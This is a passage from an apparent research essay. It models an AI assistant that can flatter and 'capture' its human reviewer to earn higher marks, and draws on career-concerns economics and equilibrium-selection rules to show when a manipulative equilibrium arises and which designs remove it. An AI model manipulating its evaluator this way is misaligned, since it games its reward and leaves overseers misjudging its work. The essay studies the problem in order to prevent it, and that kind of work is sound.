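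## What changes when the evaluator expects to be manipulated?

So far the reviewer has been equally easy to flatter whatever she thought of the assistant. A reviewer who expects flattery will be more careful. She might check more footnotes or ask a colleague to look over her marks. Suppose that before she opens the summary she forms an expectation of how likely the assistant is to flatter her, and that this expectation is accurate, so that it equals the self-prediction $p$. After a flattering summary she is now captured with probability $0.9-cp$, where $c$ measures how strongly she responds. After an honest one the probability is still 0.1. The capture estimate becomes

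$$q = p(0.9-cp)+0.1(1-p) = 0.1+0.8p-cp^2.$$

The marks stay the same, so flattery still looks better only when $q$ exceeds 0.6.

| Self-prediction $p$ | $q$ with no response | $q$ with a weak response ($c=0.2$) | $q$ with a strong response ($c=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

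With the strong response, $q$ peaks at about 0.37 when $p$ is two thirds, because beyond that point the extra checking outweighs the extra flattery. The advantage of M, $5q-3$, never rises above −1.17, so the assistant is honest whatever it expects of itself, and the manipulative equilibrium disappears.

With the weak response it survives. The threshold is where $q=0.6$:

$$0.2p^2-0.8p+0.5=0, \qquad p=\frac{0.8-\sqrt{0.24}}{0.4}\approx 0.775.$$

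An assistant that is certain it will flatter puts $q$ at 0.7 and values flattery at 5.9 and honesty at 5.4, so it still flatters. The reviewer's caution has raised the threshold from 0.625, but not enough to change this assistant's choice. The choice changes at $c=0.3$, because a reviewer facing such an assistant is captured with probability $0.9-c$.

A strong response can also leave some manipulation in place. If a captured reviewer gave flattery 12 points instead of 8, flattery would look better whenever $q$ exceeded one third. With $c=0.6$, that happens when $p$ is between about 0.43 and 0.90. An assistant that starts above 0.43 then settles at 0.90, because more flattery would make the reviewer careful enough that flattery looks worse, and less would make her trusting enough that it looks better.

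### Signal jamming

Economists have studied evaluators who expect manipulation since 1982, when Bengt Holmström proposed his model of career concerns. In it, people work hard today so that employers will think them talented and pay them more tomorrow. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) gives the simplest version of the model. A worker's output $y=\theta+a$ is the sum of talent $\theta$ and effort $a$. Nobody, including the worker, knows the talent. Employers see the output but not the effort, which costs the worker $\psi(a)$. Today's wage $t_1$ is fixed, and tomorrow's wage equals the employers' estimate of talent.

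If employers expect effort $a^*$, they subtract it from output and pay $y-a^*$. With $\bar\theta$ for average talent and $\delta$ for the weight the worker gives to tomorrow, the worker chooses $a$ to maximise

$$t_1-\psi(a)+\delta(\bar\theta+a-a^*).$$

The worker treats $a^*$ as given, since employers can't see the effort and so can't revise what they expected of it. Another unit of effort adds one unit to tomorrow's wage, so the worker stops where the marginal cost equals $\delta$. In equilibrium employers expect exactly that amount:

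$$\psi'(a^*)=\delta.$$

Suppose that effort costs $a^2/2$ and that $\delta=0.9$. The worker then supplies 0.9 units, employers subtract 0.9, and the wage equals the worker's true talent. Nobody is fooled, yet the worker has spent 0.405 on effort that didn't raise the wage. Stopping would be worse because employers would still subtract 0.9, so the worker would lose 0.81 to save 0.405. Economists call this signal jamming.

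When luck also affects output, employers respond less to it. If talent and luck are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the condition becomes

$$\psi'(a^*)=\delta\,\frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

A noisier signal is less valuable to manipulate (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022). Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrects some errors in Holmström's mathematics for the normal case and finds that the results remain qualitatively the same.

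The worker's effort at least produces something. Flattery is closer to unproductive "bias activity", which sways a subjective assessment. *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2004) credits the economist Canice Prendergast with a model in which an employee can put effort into the job or into bias activity.

### An assistant that counts its influence

An ordinary CDT assistant facing the strongly responding reviewer is in much the same position as Holmström's worker. It takes her expectation $r$ as given but counts the effect of its own summary on her state. Flattery is then worth $1+7(0.9-0.6r)=7.3-4.2r$, and honesty is worth 4.2. Flattery is the better choice if she expects honesty, because she is off her guard, but it is worth only 3.1 if she is sure of flattery. Her expectation is accurate only at $r=3.1/4.2$, where the two options are worth the same,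 so this assistant flatters about 74% of the time.

At that mixture, flattery and honesty both earn 4.2, the same as constant honesty would, so the assistant gains nothing from flattering. The reviewer, however, is captured 36% of the time instead of 10%. The assistant can't stop flattering, because if the reviewer came to expect honesty, flattery would again earn more than honesty.

The fixed-evaluator assistant avoids this trap. It gives itself no credit for capturing a trusting reviewer, so it has no reason to exploit her trust, and with $c=0.6$ it is honest from every starting belief. This result requires both the cut link and the reviewer's caution. The assistant flatters most of the time if the link is left in place. If the link is cut but the reviewer isn't cautious, an assistant whose starting belief is above 0.625 always flatters.

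### When expectations of effort confirm themselves

Holmström's simple model has only one equilibrium. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole trace this to the assumption that effort and talent add separately to output. Employers who expect more effort subtract a larger constant from every output, but another unit of effort still raises the wage by the same amount, so their expectations don't affect the worker's effort. The same thing happened with the lenient reviewer who added the same number of points to every summary.

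If effort and talent are complements, meaning that effort achieves more when talent is higher, there can be several equilibria. Dewatripont and colleagues leave these to a companion paper on government agencies, *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1998). Kaarbøe and Olsen report the result that employers' expectations of high or low effort can be self-fulfilling when effort multiplies talent.

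Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, works through a case in which output is talent times effort. If employers expect no effort, output tells them nothing about talent. They pay everyone the wage of an average worker, and nobody has a reason to work. If they expect effort $\hat e$, they divide output by $\hat e$ to estimate talent, and the worker has a reason to look good. With $g(e)$ for the cost of effort, this second equilibrium is where

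$$g'(\hat e)\,\hat e=\delta\bar\theta.$$

It is unclear what employers should conclude if they expected no effort but see some output. Tirole prefers to add noise, so that they can attribute any output to luck. Suppose that average talent is 20, $\delta$ is 0.9 and effort costs $2e+e^2/2$. Let talent and noise be normally distributed, with the variance of noise five times that of talent. If employers expect effort $\hat e$, another unit of effort is worth $18\hat e/(\hat e^2+5)$ to the worker and costs $2+e$.

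| Effort employers expect | Value of another unit of effort | Effort the worker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.72 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.86 | 1.86 |

Employers' expectations are accurate if they expect effort of 0, 1 or 2. If they expect slightly less than 1 and adjust to the effort they observe, effort falls to 0, and if they expect slightly more, it rises to 2. So 1 is a threshold like the assistant's 0.625, with a stable outcome on either side.

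The same logic can determine what people work on. Tirole imagines students who could study mathematics, Latin or both. If universities select on mathematics grades, students neglect Latin. Latin grades are then a poor measure of ability, which gives the universities a reason to keep ignoring them.

Complementarity does not guarantee several equilibria. In *Career concerns with exponential learning* (2017) effort and ability are complements, but the equilibrium is unique. Nor is complementarity necessary when the reward is all or nothing, as in an election. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, study a voter who sees results but not effort, and who re-elects a politician if the results suggest that she is abler than her challenger. They prove that two effort levels can both be equilibria, for some value of office and some cost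 of effort, exactly when

$$IR(\text{high}\mid\text{high expected})\ \ge\ IR(\text{high}\mid\text{low expected}),$$

where $IR$ is how much the higher effort adds to the chance of re-election. In one of their examples it adds about 2.3 percentage points if the voter expects high effort and 1.5 if he expects low effort. If holding office is worth 10, both levels confirm themselves whenever the extra effort costs between 0.15 and 0.23. Two societies with identical institutions could then get different conduct from their politicians. Ashworth and colleagues call it an accountability trap when voters are also worse off in one of the equilibria.

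### How far the comparison holds

The fixed-evaluator agent meets a condition of the same form, because each act in the original example looks better when the assistant expects it. In both settings, the chooser takes an expectation as given and makes it accurate by acting on it.

In the career models, the employers or the voter expect manipulation, and this matters because it determines how they interpret what they see. The original reviewer, by contrast, had no expectations, and the assistant's expectation about its own behavior was enough to make the manipulation self-fulfilling.

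Holmström's worker holds the employers' expectation of effort fixed but knows that higher output will raise their estimate of talent. A worker designed like the assistant would hold that estimate fixed too. Effort would then be a burden with no reward, and the worker would make none, whatever anybody expected. The self-confirming equilibria in the career models therefore depend on the worker considering this influence on the evaluator, whereas the assistant's arise because it is designed to ignore its influence.

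For the same reason, a worker in the no-effort equilibrium correctly believes that working would bring no reward, whereas the flattering assistant overrates the honest summary it chooses not to write. Employers in equilibrium also pay what the worker's talent is worth on average, while a captured reviewer misjudges the work.

### Do evaluators learn to allow for it?

Signal jamming is demanding for the evaluator, who has to work out how hard others are trying to impress and then correct for it. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, tested whether people manage this. They had 84 participants play managers and firms for 12 rounds. Each manager had a random ability between 0 and 19, unknown to everyone, and chose a costly effort on the same scale. In one version, the firms saw only the sum of ability and effort before making wage offers. In the other, they saw ability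 separately, which should have made effort pointless.

Managers chose an average effort of 6.96 when ability was hidden and 4.17 when it was visible. Koch and colleagues attribute the second figure, which is well above the predicted zero, largely to mistakes, since mistakes could only raise effort. The firms' average estimates of ability were close to the truth, but the most optimistic firm tended to win each manager and overpay. The share of accepted offers that lost money fell from 77% in the first six rounds to 36% in the last six.

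So people can learn to discount inflated performance, at least in a simple game. But after each round, these firms saw the true ability of every manager they had hired, and a firm that had been too generous lost money immediately. The reviewer has no comparable way to find out that she has been too lenient if nobody tells her how good the summaries really were.

### A captured or mistaken evaluator

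The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the reviewer responds to expected flattery whatever state she is in. That is doubtful, because capture may be precisely what stops her checking. Suppose she marks one summary after another, and only a reviewer who is still sound from last time applies the strong response. One who is already captured stays captured with probability 0.9 after more flattery. An honest summary still leaves her captured one time in ten. If the assistant always flatters, the long-run probability of capture satisfies

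$$q=0.9q+0.3(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=0.75.$$

This is above 0.6, so the manipulative equilibrium returns even with $c=0.6$. The reviewer's history now also matters. If she was certainly sound beforehand, an agent that is certain it will flatter would put $q$ at only 0.3 and would prefer to be honest. It prefers flattery once she is at least 50% likely to have been captured already. This kind of caution can therefore keep manipulation from starting, but it is much less effective at ending it.

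The reviewer may also misjudge $p$. If her estimate is always $k$ times the true value, her effective response is $0.6k$ instead of 0.6. The manipulative equilibrium returns when she expects less than half the flattery she gets ($k < 1/2$). An assistant that charms her while seeming candid could easily produce an error of that size. In the laboratory, the firms made the opposite error, guessing an average effort of 9.38 when it was 6.96. Overestimating flattery is safer in this example, though the example leaves out the time a suspicious reviewer spends checking honest work.

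Experience may not correct such errors. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) models an evaluator and a wider society that begin with a mistaken view of someone's ability. They see results, use their mistaken beliefs to infer effort, and so misjudge how much effort achieves. In one case, pessimism leads to weaker assessment, which makes beliefs more pessimistic. There can be several stable outcomes, and beliefs converge to each with positive probability.

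Even an accurate expectation protects the reviewer only against the behavior she expects. When she correctly expects honesty, she doesn't check, and a single flattering summary will sway her nine times in ten. A learning agent that occasionally tries flattery to see what happens would be trying it when she is most vulnerable.

### When the evaluator sees the act

Holmström's worker can correctly treat the employers' expectation as given because they never see the worker's effort. But the assistant's reviewer reads the summary. If she recognises flattery in it, she checks as hard as if she had been certain of it beforehand, whatever she actually expected. With the strong response, she is then captured with probability 0.3 after any flattering summary. A CDT assistant that understands this values flattery at 3.1 and honesty at 4.2, so it is honest. The same assistant flattered 74% of the time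 when the reviewer relied on her expectation alone. An assistant that wrongly took her trust as given would value flattery at 7.3 but receive 3.1.

Recognition changes less for the fixed-evaluator assistant. With the weak response, the capture estimate becomes $0.1+0.6p$ and the threshold rises from 0.775 to 0.83, but an assistant certain that it will flatter still puts $q$ at 0.7 and flatters.

The reviewer may also recognize the flattery too late to change the present mark, perhaps when a colleague points it out the next day. She will then expect more flattery next time and check more carefully. A CDT assistant that cares about later marks would count this against flattering her now. The fixed-evaluator assistant would not, if the designer has also cut its links to her later states. Her suspicion is part of her state, so a design that stops the assistant from valuing her capture also stops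 it from giving weight to the loss of her trust.

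## Which equilibrium should the agent settle on, and by whose standard?

The assistant in the running example averages 7.3 points in the manipulative equilibrium and 4.2 in the honest one. Yet deliberation leads to honesty from more starting points, because every self-prediction below 0.625 ends there. The same conflict arises in game theory's stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who doubts that the other will help does better to go after a hare. In the assistant's case, flattery corresponds to hunting the stag.

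Theorists have proposed several rules for selecting an equilibrium. With the original marks, the rules based on comparing the agent's own payoffs select manipulation, while those based on how well an equilibrium withstands doubt or error select honesty.

### Taking the equilibrium that pays best

Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, describes a rule called V-ratificationism. The agent discards every unratifiable option, provided that at least one option is ratifiable, and then takes the remaining option that is worth most on the supposition that it is chosen. For the assistant, this means comparing 7.3 with 4.2, so it flatters whatever it expected of itself beforehand. (Harper's rule, described earlier, compares the ratifiable options by the agent's present beliefs instead, so its verdict here still depends on the self-prediction.)

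Some cases make a rule like this attractive. In Skyrms's Nice Demon, an agent that does what the demon predicted gets 1 for one act and 2 for the other, and *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) calls the act worth 2 the rational choice. But that act is also safer for an agent that has no idea what the demon predicted, so the case doesn't show that the higher payoff is the reason to choose it.

In the assistant's case, the rule partly restores the incentive that the designer removed. If the reviewer stayed as sound as she is after an honest summary, flattery would score 2.5 points less than honesty. It scores 3.1 points more only because the comparison between equilibria includes the 5.6 points gained by capturing her. An EDT assistant compares the same two numbers. It differs from an assistant that follows V-ratificationism only when the act with the higher average mark isn't ratifiable,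 as with the reviewer whose capture added ten points to every mark. The EDT assistant would flatter her for 10 points instead of 5, while the V-ratificationist would be honest.

Game theorists call their version of the rule payoff dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player does better in it. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave this criterion priority in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), though Harsanyi later stopped doing so. The usual objection is that a player can't be sure the others will aim for the better equilibrium. This objection is weaker for a single deliberator, since the only other "player" is the agent's forecast of itself. That forecast is equally accurate in both equilibria, so only the assistant's mark distinguishes them. The criterion doesn't count the reviewer, who would be worse off, because the reviewer isn't a player.

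### Personal equilibrium

Economists have studied choices whose value to a person depends on what she expected to choose. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, assume that people care about both outcomes and gains or losses relative to their recent expectations, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A *personal equilibrium* is a plan that a person would want to carry out, given that she expected to carry it out.

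Their example is a shopper deciding whether to buy shoes that are worth $100 to her and cost $120. Suppose she counts each gain once and each loss three times, on top of their ordinary value.

| | Value of buying | Value of not buying |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to buy | 100 − 120 = −20 | 120 − 300 = −180 |
| She expected not to buy | −20 + 100 − 360 = −280 | 0 |

If she expected to buy the shoes, going home without them feels like a loss, so she buys them. If she expected to keep her money, paying feels like a loss, so she doesn't buy them. With these weights, either plan is self-fulfilling at any price between $50 and $200. There is also an unstable mixed equilibrium, in which she buys with a probability of about 0.64 when the price is $120.

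Kőszegi and Rabin propose that the shopper will follow her *preferred personal equilibrium*, the one with the highest expected utility in advance, because a person can make any plan she knows she will carry out. She therefore plans to keep her money, which is worth 0, rather than buy, which is worth −20. They prove that when everything is certain, people who follow this rule choose exactly as they would if they had no feelings about gains and losses.

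Selecting the equilibrium by the agent's own payoff protects the shopper from an expensive habit that she would otherwise follow because she expected to. The same rule leads the assistant to plan to flatter its reviewer. The rule is hard to object to in the shopper's case because she alone bears the consequences of her plan, but the assistant's plan affects a reviewer whose interests don't enter the calculation.

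### Choosing a policy in advance

An agent could also ask which policy it would have committed to before the situation arose. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study this standard, under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If the assistant flatters with probability $p$, it earns $7.3p+4.2(1-p)$ on average, so the best policy by this standard is to flatter every time.

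Commitment can produce manipulation even where no manipulative equilibrium exists. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) distinguishes a decision made at the last moment from a commitment made early enough to determine what the person expects. Someone might be better off expecting to buy expensive insurance, yet always avoid the expense when the time comes, so she will insure only if she can commit early. The assistant with the uniformly lenient reviewer is in the same position. A commitment to flattery would earn it 10 points, but at the moment of choice, with the reviewer's state held fixed, honesty scores 3 points more than flattery. The assistant therefore violates the principle, discussed in Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, that a plan is rational to choose in advance exactly when it is rational to carry out.

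Cooper and colleagues study another way CDT might reach the best policy, in which the agent suspects that it may be a simulation inside the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, a player who gives this a probability of one half values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both. They prove that when the environment depends smoothly enough on the agent's policy, there are always beliefs of this kind under which the best policy is *one* of those that CDT allows.

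Other policies may be allowed too, and the assistant provides an example. Suppose that it writes two summaries, as in decoupled approval, one that affects the reviewer and one that she marks, and that it can't tell which it is writing. If it is writing the summary that affects her, flattery is worth $1.6+4p$ more than honesty, because a captured reviewer is more generous to whatever the assistant writes next. If it is writing the one that she marks, flattery is worth $4p-2.5$ more. With equal chances, the advantage is

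$$\tfrac12(1.6+4p)+\tfrac12(4p-2.5)=4p-0.45.$$

Honesty is still an equilibrium, but the threshold has fallen from 0.625 to about 0.11. Because the assistant is uncertain which summary it is writing, it again gets some credit for capturing her.

### Risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's other criterion, risk dominance, concerns how much a player loses by being wrong about what the other player will do. In a game with two players and two acts each, the criterion compares equilibria by the product of two losses: what each player would lose by departing from the equilibrium alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

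To apply this to the assistant, suppose the forecaster names one act and earns a point for being right. The forecaster loses one point by departing from either equilibrium, while the assistant loses 2.5 by departing from honesty and 1.5 by departing from flattery. The products of their losses are 2.5 for honesty and 1.5 for flattery, so honesty is risk-dominant. Because the forecaster's loss is the same in both cases, the risk-dominant act is the one worth more at a self-prediction of 0.5, where honesty is worth 5.0 and flattery 4.5.

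In the notation of the general condition, risk dominance selects honesty when

$$\frac{l}{g+l}>\frac{q_H+q_M}{2}.$$

The left side is the capture estimate above which flattery looks better, and the right side is the average of the two capture probabilities. In the example, the inequality is 0.6 > 0.5.

Philosophers have arrived at the same comparison without starting from games. *Tournament Decision Theory* turns the margins from Barnett's graded ratifiability into a rule that an agent should take whichever of two options has the greater margin. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* similarly advises agents to ignore news about how good things are before they act. In a comment on Schwarz's post *Decision problems without equilibria*, Gallow explains that an act is valuable as a means because it makes the world better, so an agent should want the best news about how much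 its act improves things, however bad the world turns out to be. For the assistant, a captured reviewer is good news about the world, and under this principle, it should disregard that news when comparing flattery with honesty.

The margin rule can make an agent pass up a much better equilibrium. In the two-box problem from the discussion of the general condition, players who choose A expect $10,000 and those who choose B expect $1,001,000. But to someone who has settled on A, it looks $10,000 better than B, while to someone who has settled on B, it looks only $1,000 better than A. The margin rule therefore recommends A. In Gallow's variant of an example from Schwarz's post, the rule implies that a traveller should go to a city where he will be tortured, at a value of −20, although people who go elsewhere can expect −1. If he has settled on the city with torture, going there looks 10 better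 than the alternatives, whereas if he has settled on going elsewhere, that looks only 9 better than torture.

Margins are also harder to use with more than two options. Ralph Wedgwood defends one extension, which compares each option with the average value of all the options, supposing that the agent chooses that option. With two acts, honesty beats its average by 1.25 and flattery by 0.75. Adding the blank page again as a third option changes these margins to 2.23 and 2.93, so a useless option has switched the recommendation from honesty to flattery. *Tournament Decision Theory* criticises Wedgwood's approach for reversals of this sort and instead compares the options in pairs, where honesty wins both of its pairings.

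### What small errors select

Risk dominance also emerges from models in which no player applies it. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied populations that play a game repeatedly. Most players adopt whichever act does best against recent play, but a few choose at random by mistake. In H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players respond to a sample of past play, again with occasional mistakes. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if, as mistakes become extremely rare, the population still spends a substantial share of its time there in the long run.

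Suppose a hundred assistants share a pool of reviewers, and each assistant infers how many reviewers are captured from the share of flattering summaries in the previous round. If all the assistants are honest, at least 63 must flatter by mistake in the same round before flattery looks better to the rest. If all of them flatter, 38 mistaken honest summaries are enough to make honesty look better. When mistakes are rare, 38 at once are far more likely than 63, so the population spends nearly all its time in the honest equilibrium. In two-action coordination games like this one, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

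Suppose a single assistant, which has a memory instead of a population, estimates $p$ from its last ten summaries and makes the wrong choice one time in a hundred. It needs seven mistakes within ten summaries to leave honesty, but only four to leave flattery. For any given ten summaries, the chance of seven mistakes is about one in 850 billion, and the chance of four is about one in 500,000. Honesty is therefore far more robust, but stochastic stability describes long-run behavior that a designer may never see. An assistant that starts out flattering would continue through hundreds of thousands of summaries before mistakes were likely to move it to honesty.

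The result also requires mistakes to be about equally likely in both equilibria. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that if error rates can differ from state to state, then for any strict equilibrium there are error rates that select it. An assistant that experiments often while it is honest and rarely while it flatters could therefore spend most of its time flattering.

A single agent makes no mistakes of action when it deliberates without acting. In Skyrms's model, it then settles on whichever equilibrium its starting belief leads to. The only part of the argument that still applies is that an equilibrium with a wider basin of attraction tolerates larger errors in the starting belief.

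### Noise and sharper optimisation

Noise can do more than move an agent between equilibria, because enough of it removes one of them. Suppose that the assistant doesn't always take the better act but is more likely to take it when it leads by more. The logit rule, which economists and machine-learning researchers both use, sets the probability of flattery to

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(4p-2.5))}.$$

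$k$ measures how sharply the assistant responds to a difference in value. At $k=0$, it chooses at random. At $k=1$, an act that is better by one point is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $k=3$, it is about 20 times as likely. The probability $p$ appears on both sides of the equation because the assistant predicts its own noisy behaviour accurately.

| $k$ | Self-predictions that satisfy the rule |
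|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 0.007, 0.79, 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.0006, 0.69, 0.987 |

At $k=1$ there is a single equilibrium. An assistant that starts out certain it will flatter calculates that, given its noise, it will flatter only 82% of the time. Each time it revises its estimate of the reviewer to match, the figure falls, first to 68%, then to 56%, and eventually to 11.5%. At $k=3$ there are three equilibria. The middle one is an unstable threshold, and an assistant that starts above it ends up flattering almost 99% of the time.

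The manipulative equilibrium appears when $k$ reaches about 1.93, so sharper optimisation can create it even if the payoffs and the ease of capturing the reviewer stay the same. A designer might test a noisy version of the assistant and find it mostly honest from every starting point. Making the assistant better at maximising its mark could then introduce a stable outcome that those tests could not have found.

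Whether the assistant reaches that outcome depends on how the designer sharpens it. If $k$ rises slowly from zero and the self-prediction keeps up, the assistant follows the equilibrium that starts at 0.50 as it falls towards complete honesty. A sharp assistant that starts with a high self-prediction, perhaps because of its training text, settles on the manipulative equilibrium.

Keeping the assistant noisy also has a drawback, because at $k=1$ more than one summary in nine is still flattering. The best compromise in this example is just below the critical value. At $k=1.9$, the assistant flatters less than 1% of the time and has no manipulative equilibrium, although it takes a few dozen rounds of deliberation to reach that rate when it starts from certain flattery. A small error in estimating the marks could put such an assistant above the critical value, where a manipulative equilibrium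 exists.

### Must rationality single one out?

All these rules are meant to select one equilibrium, but a pluralist holds that rationality permits each of them. *Tournament Decision Theory* reports that Robert Bassett, discussing a case like the two-box problem, finds both options intuitively rational. A note adds that the margin rule could accommodate this view by comparing margins only when neither option is ratifiable. The amended rule would permit the assistant either to flatter or to be honest.

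Pluralism is easy to accept in some ordinary choices. *Tournament Decision Theory* describes a person who may adopt one of two children and who judges her options partly by how good they are for her own child. Whichever child she adopts, she may be glad of her choice. Few people would say that one of the choices must be a mistake.

Ordinary CDT isn't pluralist in this sense. It requires one particular act at every self-prediction except the threshold, but which act depends on the self-prediction. Hare and Hedden call this feature Decision Dependence, and they discuss it in theories of what people *subjectively* ought to do, meaning what makes sense given their beliefs. For example, a guest who is offered delicious-looking food that secretly contains botulism subjectively ought to eat it. Under Decision Dependence, the relevant beliefs include the person's opinion of what she is about to do.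 So two assistants with the same marks and the same knowledge of reviewers ought to act differently if one expects to flatter and the other doesn't.

This seems wrong to many philosophers because the agent can make either opinion true. Joyce argues that a decision creates evidence that outweighs the agent's record. If so, a traveller who knows he is too lazy to leave Aleppo shouldn't treat his laziness as a reason to go to Damascus, and the assistant shouldn't treat a record of flattery as a reason to flatter. But this argument only rules out using the starting belief to settle the matter. The assistant still has two acts that each look best once chosen, so the argument supports pluralism as much as any particular selection rule.

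Defenders of CDT accept the dependence. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt answers Egan's cases by pointing out that CDT's earlier advice doesn't bind an agent whose beliefs have since changed. That reply works well when an agent's first inclination undermines itself, but here each change of belief strengthens the original advice. Lauro and Huttegger's appeal to structural instability doesn't help either, because the running example is structurally stable.

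Spencer uses a version of Skyrms's three-shell example to defend the view that what an agent should do can depend on what it expects to do. Only shell A is ratifiable, but those who take it can expect $5, while those who take B or C can expect $9. Spencer thinks an agent that is confident of taking A must take it, but an agent that isn't confident may not. He calls his theory rational pluralism, meaning that different quantities can make an act rational on different occasions, not that every equilibrium is permissible.

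Part of Spencer's argument bears on V-ratificationism. He scores a decision rule by the value the agent expects from following it, given its present beliefs. He proves that, among rules that depend only on the agent's beliefs and desires, none scores higher than maximising present expected utility. An assistant with a self-prediction of 0.5 expects 5.0 from honesty and 4.5 from flattery. On its present beliefs, jumping to the manipulative equilibrium would lower its expected mark by half a point, even though the mark it would actually receive there is 7.3. This result depends on the assistant's false assumption that its summary doesn't affect the reviewer, so the argument gives the assistant a reason not to jump only while it keeps that assumption.

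### Raising the mark for flattery

The robust case for honesty depends on the marks reviewers give. Suppose that a captured reviewer gives a flattering summary 10 points instead of 8, while a sound reviewer marks as before and flattery still captures her nine times in ten. The advantage of flattery becomes $5.6p-2.3$, and the value of $p$ above which flattery is better falls to about 0.41.

| Rule | Flattery earns 8 from a captured reviewer | Flattery earns 10 |
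|---|---|---|
| Best ratifiable option, payoff dominance, preferred personal equilibrium | Flattery (7.3 against 4.2) | Flattery (9.1 against 4.2) |
| Best policy in advance | Flattery | Flattery |
| Risk dominance, or the margin rule | Honesty (2.5 against 1.5) | Flattery (3.3 against 2.3) |
| Stochastic stability with 100 assistants | Honesty (63 errors to leave, against 38) | Flattery (59 errors to leave, against 42) |
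| Logit rule with $k=1$ | One equilibrium, 11.5% flattery | One equilibrium, 95% flattery |
| CDT with present beliefs | Honesty below 0.625 | Honesty below 0.41 |
| Pluralism | Either | Either |

The logit result changes most. Noise that had removed the manipulative equilibrium now removes the honest one, which exists only when $k$ exceeds about 1.17. Raising $k$ slowly from 0 would now lead the assistant to flattery.

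Risk dominance reverses when the captured reviewer's mark for flattery passes 9. Only a captured reviewer gives that mark, so which equilibrium counts as robust depends on her judgement when it is least reliable. The designer's ranking doesn't change, because a sound reviewer still gives honesty 4 and flattery 1. A rule that followed the designer's standard would select the equilibrium in which the reviewer is more likely to be sound, however highly a captured reviewer marks flattery. But to apply that rule, the agent would need to know which of the reviewer's states counts as sound, and the fixed-evaluator design was attractive partly because it was supposed to spare the designer from defining improper influence.

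## Which designs remove the manipulative equilibrium?

A designer who doesn't want to rely on the assistant to choose the honest equilibrium can try to make it the only one. Flattery looks better to the assistant whenever its capture estimate $q$ exceeds 0.6, so a design removes the manipulative equilibrium if it keeps $q$ below 0.6 even when the assistant is certain that it will flatter. Changing the marks also works if flattery then looks better only when $q$ exceeds 0.9. Weaker changes only raise how likely the assistant must think it is to flatter before flattery looks better.

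### Choosing the baseline

The most direct design changes the baseline, the conduct from which the assistant infers the reviewer's state. If the baseline is a fixed policy that flatters with probability $m$, the capture estimate is $0.1+0.8m$ whatever the assistant expects itself to do. The assistant then has one best act, which is honesty if $m$ is below 0.625. The table shows the two summaries' values under different baselines, first with the original marks and then with a captured reviewer who gives flattery 10 points instead of 8.

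| Baseline | Capture estimate | Honesty against flattery, original marks | Honesty against flattery, higher mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate self-prediction | 0.1 to 0.9 | Depends on $p$ | Depends on $p$ |
| Random choice between H and M | 0.5 | 5.0 against 4.5 | 5.0 against 5.5 |
| Trusted honest policy | 0.1 | 4.2 against 1.7 | 4.2 against 1.9 |
| Present state, if she is sound | 0 | 4 against 1 | 4 against 1 |
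| Present state, if she is captured | 1 | 6 against 8 | 6 against 10 |

Koen Holtman suggested the random baseline for the football player. Here it makes the assistant honest, but honesty scores only half a point more than flattery, and it wins only if a captured reviewer gives flattery less than 9. The result also depends on how the designer lists the options. If the list contains one honest summary and two equally effective styles of flattery, a random choice flatters two thirds of the time. That is above the 0.625 threshold, so the assistant flatters even with the original marks.

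The honest baseline is much more robust, because a captured reviewer would have to give flattery more than 33 points to overturn it. To use it, the designer describes one trustworthy way of behaving, such as giving a plain summary, and simulates the reviewer's response. That is easier than listing every improper influence. But the simulation starts from the reviewer's current state. If she is already captured and would stay captured with probability 0.7 after a plain summary, the assistant values flattery at 5.9 and honesty at 5.4, so it flatters her.

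Farquhar and colleagues place two restrictions on the state that a path-specific agent attributes to the evaluator. First, it must not depend on the consequences of the present act, because that would restore the incentive to control it. Second, it must not depend on the agent's current policy, because the standard convergence proofs assume that an act in a given situation has a fixed expected reward. With a fixed baseline, flattery's lead over honesty is a constant, $5q-3$, and the assistant only has to learn whether it is positive. With the assistant's own policy as the baseline, the lead is $4p-2.5$, so every change in the policy also changes what the policy is being trained towards. Accurate self-prediction meets the first restriction but not the second, so it can remove the incentive to manipulate and still leave a manipulative equilibrium.

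### Freezing the evaluator

Freezing the reviewer's state at its present value needs no simulation, but it works only if she is sound at the time. Suppose the assistant can see her state and freezes it afresh before each summary. It is honest while she is sound, but each honest summary has a 10% chance of leaving her captured. While she is captured, it flatters her, and each flattering summary has a 90% chance of keeping her captured. In the long run she is captured half the time, and half the summaries are flattering. If the designer instead freezes her state once, while she is sound, the assistant is always honest and she is captured only 10% of the time.

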